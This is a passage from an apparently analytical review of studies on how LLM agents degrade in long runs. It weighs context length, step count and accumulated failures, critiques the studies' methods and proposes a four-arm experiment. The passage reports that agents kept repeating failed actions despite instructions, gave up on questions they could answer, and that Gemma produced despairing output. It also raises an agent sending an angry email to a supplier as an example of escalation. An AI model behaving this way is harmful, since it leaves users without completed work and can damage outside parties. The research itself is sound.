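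| Version | How the operations arrive | What the model can see | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One per turn | The full history | −0.44 |
| Compressed | One per turn | Recent turns and a carried-over state | −0.69 |
| Padded | All in one turn | All the operations | −0.40 |

Each doubling therefore cut the odds of success to about 64% of their previous value in the natural version and to 50% in the compressed one. Because the odds fell faster with the shorter context, Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

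But compression removes information as well as text. Mittal notes that the model loses its own earlier reasoning. DeLoop's agents also did worse after compaction, and the extra loops were traced to the missing record in tests with matched lengths. The faster decline shows that losing information does harm, but not that extra text is harmless.

To test the effect of extra text, the study would need a version with the same operations and more tokens. The "padded" version contains no filler, despite its name. It puts all the operations into a single prompt, which probably makes its input shorter than the natural version's because it leaves out the model's replies between operations. In both versions, more operations also mean more text, so either the number of operations or the amount of text could explain the slopes of −0.44 and −0.40.

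The tasks are also short and artificial. Thirty-two brief instructions and replies probably come to a few thousand tokens, a length at which context rot is usually mild. Most of the models are old or small, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 1B. Even a perfect result at these lengths would not show how a current model behaves at 100,000 tokens.

The fourth task is closer to an agent's work. The agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and has to inspect each one to learn where to go next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of two and four steps, and succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight. If the risk of failure per step were constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time on chains of sixteen (0.87 × 0.87), but it succeeded 13% of the time.

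Every score on this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 attempts. Two successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 38%, far below 76%. The risk per step therefore seems to have risen along the chain. Mittal reports a similar pattern in long runs generally, with accuracy per step falling from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The simple version of the steps account doesn't predict a rise in risk, so some other effect, such as context length or earlier errors, may be causing it.

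The fall from 58% to 44% could also come from early mistakes that carry forward. In the balance task, an agent that gets one sum wrong will report wrong balances from then on, even if it handles every later operation correctly. The fall is evidence of a growing risk of new mistakes only if the scoring corrects for these carried-over errors.

The study's projections are also unreliable. At the average reliability of 0.61 per step that they use, the success rate for an eight-step task should be 0.61^8, or about 0.02, but the paper projects 0.42. For 100 steps it projects 0.24, where the formula gives practically zero. The published figures may be averages of separate projections for each model and task. In that case, they reflect a mixture of tasks that models nearly always complete and tasks they nearly always fail, and are of little use for predicting how a typical agent performs as its run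 gets longer.

### The same task in a longer history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, lengthened the history instead. They split web tasks into two parts, the second depending on the first. For example, an agent first looks for hotels near a certain airport, and later the user asks for restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens.

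GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the tasks with nothing inserted and 2.7% with 150,000 tokens of context. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Many agents repeated the same ineffective action until they ran out of steps, although they had instructions not to repeat the last action and to try to break out of loops. Across all context lengths, 44% of GPT-4.1's runs ended in a loop, as did 43% of o4-mini's, 21% of Llama 4's and 17% of Claude 3.7's.

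Agents in Chung and colleagues' study succeeded less often with a longer history and looped a lot, but the study doesn't show that the longer history caused the loops. Chung and colleagues found no clear trend in the types of error as the context grew, and they don't give separate loop rates for each length. Albayaydh and colleagues still cite these results in their review as evidence that long histories cause loops.

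The review also says agents lost track of their goal or looped, rather than failing to retrieve information. But in 72% of GPT-4.1's runs, the agent never got back to the right website, and Chung and colleagues count this as a retrieval failure. The figure was 48% for Claude 3.7 and about 40% for the other two models.

When the researchers inserted records, they lengthened the context and also moved the agent to the last page of the last inserted task, so it had to find its way back to the right site. With nothing inserted, the agent presumably started the second part where the first had ended. Success dropped sharply once the researchers inserted any records, so the move may explain part of the loss.

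The records also contained many actions that an agent could continue. In one case, an agent that should have looked for a map of a Six Flags park in Mexico tended to keep searching Yelp for restaurants, the last inserted task. This is more like copying than dilution, and the same number of tokens from a legal document might have done much less harm.

A remedy the researchers tried also suggests that total length wasn't the main obstacle. Before each action, they had the model summarise the parts of the history relevant to its current task, and added the summary to the context. Although this made the context longer, Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini all did somewhat better at 150,000 tokens. Similarly, *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that, at the same total length, models did worse when the answer was buried in dense tool logs.

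### Planting errors at a fixed length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, kept the length fixed and varied the number of errors. Their task is deliberately easy. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn, the model looks up the number for one given word and adds it to a running total. The researchers wrote an artificial history in which a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong, then checked whether the model got turn 100 right. They scored only the latest addition, so the model didn't lose points for starting from a wrong total.

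With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. The histories had the same number of turns and nearly the same length, so the errors must have caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence that earlier failures cause breakdowns than a log in which failures and text increase together.

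Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the longer context, but the number of steps had also grown. A side experiment suggests that the decline depends on whether the steps depend on one another. Models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when each turn only required looking up a number, or only adding two numbers. These simpler tasks also accumulate turns and text, but no answer depends on an earlier one.

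Planted errors had no such effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Agents built on reasoning models may therefore be less vulnerable, though an agent repairing software can't ignore its earlier steps as easily as a model that adds up numbers.

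Showing the model only its latest turns also raised accuracy in a test on Gemma 3 12B. In the addition task, the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so cutting the history removes old errors without losing useful information. The result is therefore compatible with Mittal's apparently opposite result for compressed histories. As with CodeGym and BrowseComp, the effect of a shorter context depends on what the harness removes.

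The failures in these tests are wrong totals, though, not loops. To find similar behaviour in agents, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% in the household game ALFWorld and 33% in the shopping simulation WebShop resemble self-conditioning, their name for the effect of a model's earlier errors on its later ones. But they picked out failures in which the agent kept repeating its mistakes, so the percentages measure how common that pattern is, not whether earlier errors caused the later ones.

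### What an error message adds

The planted totals were wrong, but nothing in the history showed this. An agent's failed command, however, usually comes with an error message. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) put a failed call and its error message into the history of six small models. The probability that they would make the same call next, out of four possible actions, rose from 6% to 54%, even though the error message should have discouraged it.

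Gumaan separated the failure from the added text by replacing the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The neutral message still produced 83% of the increase, so most of the harm came from having the call's wording in the context, as expected from copying. The error message made repetition slightly more likely in the tool-calling test, partly because it repeated the tool's name and inputs, but slightly less likely in a program-repair test.

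If an agent loops after twenty similar failed calls, the cause may be their similarity, and twenty similar successful calls might have had nearly the same effect. A regression that includes the number of failures but not the number of similar calls would attribute to the failures an effect that comes from the agent copying its earlier calls.

Gumaan also let the models run freely and found that deleting a failed call before the next attempt led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats. This result and the finding that the call's wording causes repetition can both hold, because the failed calls came from different sources. In the probability test, the researcher chose the failed calls, and the models were unlikely to make them unprompted. In a free run, the model chooses the call itself, so it tends to make the same call again when the record is gone, as in DeLoop's deletion tests.

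Describing the failure without including the exact call worked better than either alternative, removing 76% of the increase and eliminating exact repeats. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. However, all six models had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B rarely repeated a call when the record was in its context, so the harm from a single call's wording may occur mostly in very small models.

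Agents in live runs also repeat actions more often when something goes wrong. *StressWeb* (2026) disturbs the websites that agents use with what it calls semantic perturbations. Agents took the same action twice in a row in 58.4% of runs on the ordinary websites, and in more than 96% of runs under two kinds of disturbance. One agent repeated an action 92 times in a row. The disturbed runs may also have been longer, which would have given agents more text and more chances to repeat themselves.

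### Searches that end without an answer

Giving up may have a different cause from looping. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four open models on three sets of research questions, with a limit of 100 turns. They call an ending inconclusive if the agent gives up, or if it gives a wrong answer while saying it couldn't verify everything. On BrowseComp, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4% of Qwen3.5-397B's ended this way. Neither model hit the turn limit or filled its context window (about 200,000 tokens for GLM and 256,000 for Qwen) in any BrowseComp run.

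The models also gave up on questions they could answer. The researchers ran each question five times, and inconclusive endings were also common among the failed attempts at questions that the model usually answered correctly.

Among longer runs, a larger share ended inconclusively. This could happen even if a longer context didn't make the agent more likely to quit. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 10% chance of finding the answer at each step, and the other half are impossible. Suppose also that the agent has a 2% chance of giving up at each step, however long the context is. Of the runs that end at step 1, 29% end because the agent gives up. By step 30 the figure is 83%, because most runs on easy questions have already ended.

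Xia and colleagues also measured how much the agent struggled in each run. A judge model marked a step as a struggle if the agent's reasoning showed repeated failed attempts or no progress, and the struggle score was the percentage of such steps in the run. Inconclusive endings generally became more common as the struggle score rose among runs of similar length, and as length rose among runs with similar struggle scores. Length and failure therefore appear to have separate effects.

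But the score measures the share of struggling steps, so it doesn't hold the number of failures fixed. An agent that struggles on 40% of its steps has 8 failures after 20 steps and 24 after 60 steps. The apparent effect of length could come from the 16 extra failures or from the 40 extra steps. The comparison would be more useful if it used the number of struggling steps instead of the percentage.

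The struggle score is also partly circular. The judge counts a step as a struggle if the agent says it still can't find the answer, and an agent that gives up usually says so in its last step. In a run of ten steps, that one step adds ten percentage points to the score. The test would be fairer if it left out the last few steps or compared several attempts at the same question.

The researchers then asked agents to continue after an inconclusive ending, up to twice per run. This barely changed the results. GLM-4.7's rate on BrowseComp went from 58.2% to 57.8%, and Qwen's from 53.4% to 53.0%. Summarising the history made a large difference. The table shows Qwen3.5-397B's results on BrowseComp when the harness did this at different lengths.

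| Summary above | Correct (%) | Inconclusive (%) | Unfinished (%) | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| 64,000 tokens | 45.0 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 41.7 |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 50.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |

The lower the limit, the less often the agent gave up, even though it made roughly two to three times as many tool calls as without summaries. The number of steps therefore can't be the main reason these agents quit. The researchers chose the limits, so this is an experiment, unlike the comparison of struggle scores.

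Most of the runs that no longer ended inconclusively still didn't succeed. At the lowest limit, inconclusive endings fell by 51 percentage points, while unfinished runs rose by 38 and correct answers by about 12. Xia and colleagues don't count loops, so some agents may have repeated old searches instead of giving up. The drop in inconclusive endings was smaller on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents. There, summaries every ten turns lowered Qwen's inconclusive rate only from 23.6% to 20.9%.

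A summary shortens the context and also removes much of the record of failed searches, so either change could have kept the agent going. A comparison with another method hints that removing the record matters more. That method deletes all tool results except the latest but apparently keeps the agent's own reasoning. At the same 32,000-token limit on BrowseComp, 19.4% of Qwen's runs still ended inconclusively with this method, compared with 2.4% with summaries. For GLM-4.7, the figures were 33.6% and 1.4%.

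An agent writes in its reasoning that it still hasn't found anything, so leaving that reasoning in the context may encourage the agent to give up. This is weaker evidence than planted errors would be, because the two methods don't keep the context at the same average length. A summary may also suggest a next step that restarts the search.

### Repeated rejection

Failures are simpler to study in conversations where a user keeps rejecting the model's answers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models impossible number puzzles and told them after every attempt that they were wrong. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration or despair, where the top scores include complete incoherence.

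In eight-turn conversations, the average score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the last. More than 70% of these conversations reached a score of at least 5, compared with fewer than 1% of conversations with the tested models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. At the highest scores, Gemma's replies broke down into fragments, apologies and long rows of emoticons.

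In this study, the number of rejections, the number of turns and the amount of text all rise together. All five types of conversation involve rejection, so none can serve as a neutral control. A neutral control would be an equally long conversation in which the puzzles are solvable and the user just asks for the next one. If Gemma's score rose there too, rejection couldn't be the whole explanation.

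But other results make length an unlikely cause. Eight turns about a number puzzle probably fill only a small part of the context window. When the researchers added reassuring sentences to the prompts in three-turn conversations, Gemma's average score fell from 4.3 to 2.0, even though they made the conversation longer and the user still rejected every answer. Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies lowered the share of high scores from 35% to 0.3% across the tests. The type of model and the content of the conversation evidently matter a great deal.

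The study may be relevant to escalation, which neither dilution nor lost information explains well. An agent that writes an angry email to a supplier is also responding to a series of apparent failures. But the study measures frustrated language in conversations and doesn't test whether an agent with tools would act on it.

### An experiment with four arms

None of these studies varies length and failures independently in the same agent while holding the number of steps fixed. Researchers could do this with four versions of one history, each followed by a live run:

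| Arm | Context at the start (tokens) | Failed steps in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Short, few failures | 20,000 | 4 of 40 |
| Short, many failures | 20,000 | 20 of 40 |
| Long, few failures | 100,000 | 4 of 40 |
| Long, many failures | 100,000 | 20 of 40 |

Every history would contain 40 actions, and the agent would then continue for up to 40 more steps. The researchers would lengthen the long histories with neutral text, such as unrelated documentation attached to the tool results. They would spread it evenly so that the distance to the latest result stays the same in every arm. Du and colleagues found that even blank filler can lower accuracy, so neutral text would still test the effect of length.

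All four arms have to keep the full record of actions in the context. Shortening histories by deleting old steps would repeat the problem with Mittal's compressed version. The researchers would also have to match the length of error messages and successful results, and use equally varied calls in every arm, so that copying isn't mistaken for an effect of failure.

The failed steps must not leave the agent worse off in any other way. An agent with twenty failed steps would normally have learned less and made less progress. To avoid this, the 16 steps that differ between the arms could be attempts to read files unrelated to the task. The software and the useful information would then be identical across the arms when the live run begins.

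The accounts make different predictions about how often breakdowns follow:

| Arm | Length account | Steps account | Failures account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, few failures | Low | Same in all arms | Low |
| Short, many failures | Low | Same in all arms | High |
| Long, few failures | High | Same in all arms | Low |
| Long, many failures | High | Same in all arms | High |

If length and failures each contribute separately to breakdowns, the last arm would have the most breakdowns, and each of the two middle arms would have more than the first. Length and failures might also reinforce each other. A model might work well with 20 failures in a short history, or with 100,000 tokens of smooth progress, but break down when the history is that long and contains that many failures. The regression model would then need an extra term that multiplies *L* by *F*.

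Equal rates in all four arms would fit the steps account but wouldn't prove it, because the number of steps never changes. Testing it would take two more histories, each 100,000 tokens long with four failures, one containing 10 actions and the other 40. The actions should depend on one another, since Sinha and colleagues found hardly any decline when the actions were independent.

About 400 runs would be enough for this experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in breakdowns from 10% to 20%, researchers need about 200 runs on each side of a comparison. Each of the four arms counts towards both comparisons, so each arm needs only about 100 runs. Detecting an interaction of the same size between length and failures would take about four times as many runs.

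Researchers should count loops, malformed calls, escalation and giving up separately, because a single breakdown rate could hide two effects that cancel out. With shorter histories, the search agents gave up less often, but the CodeGym agents looped more.
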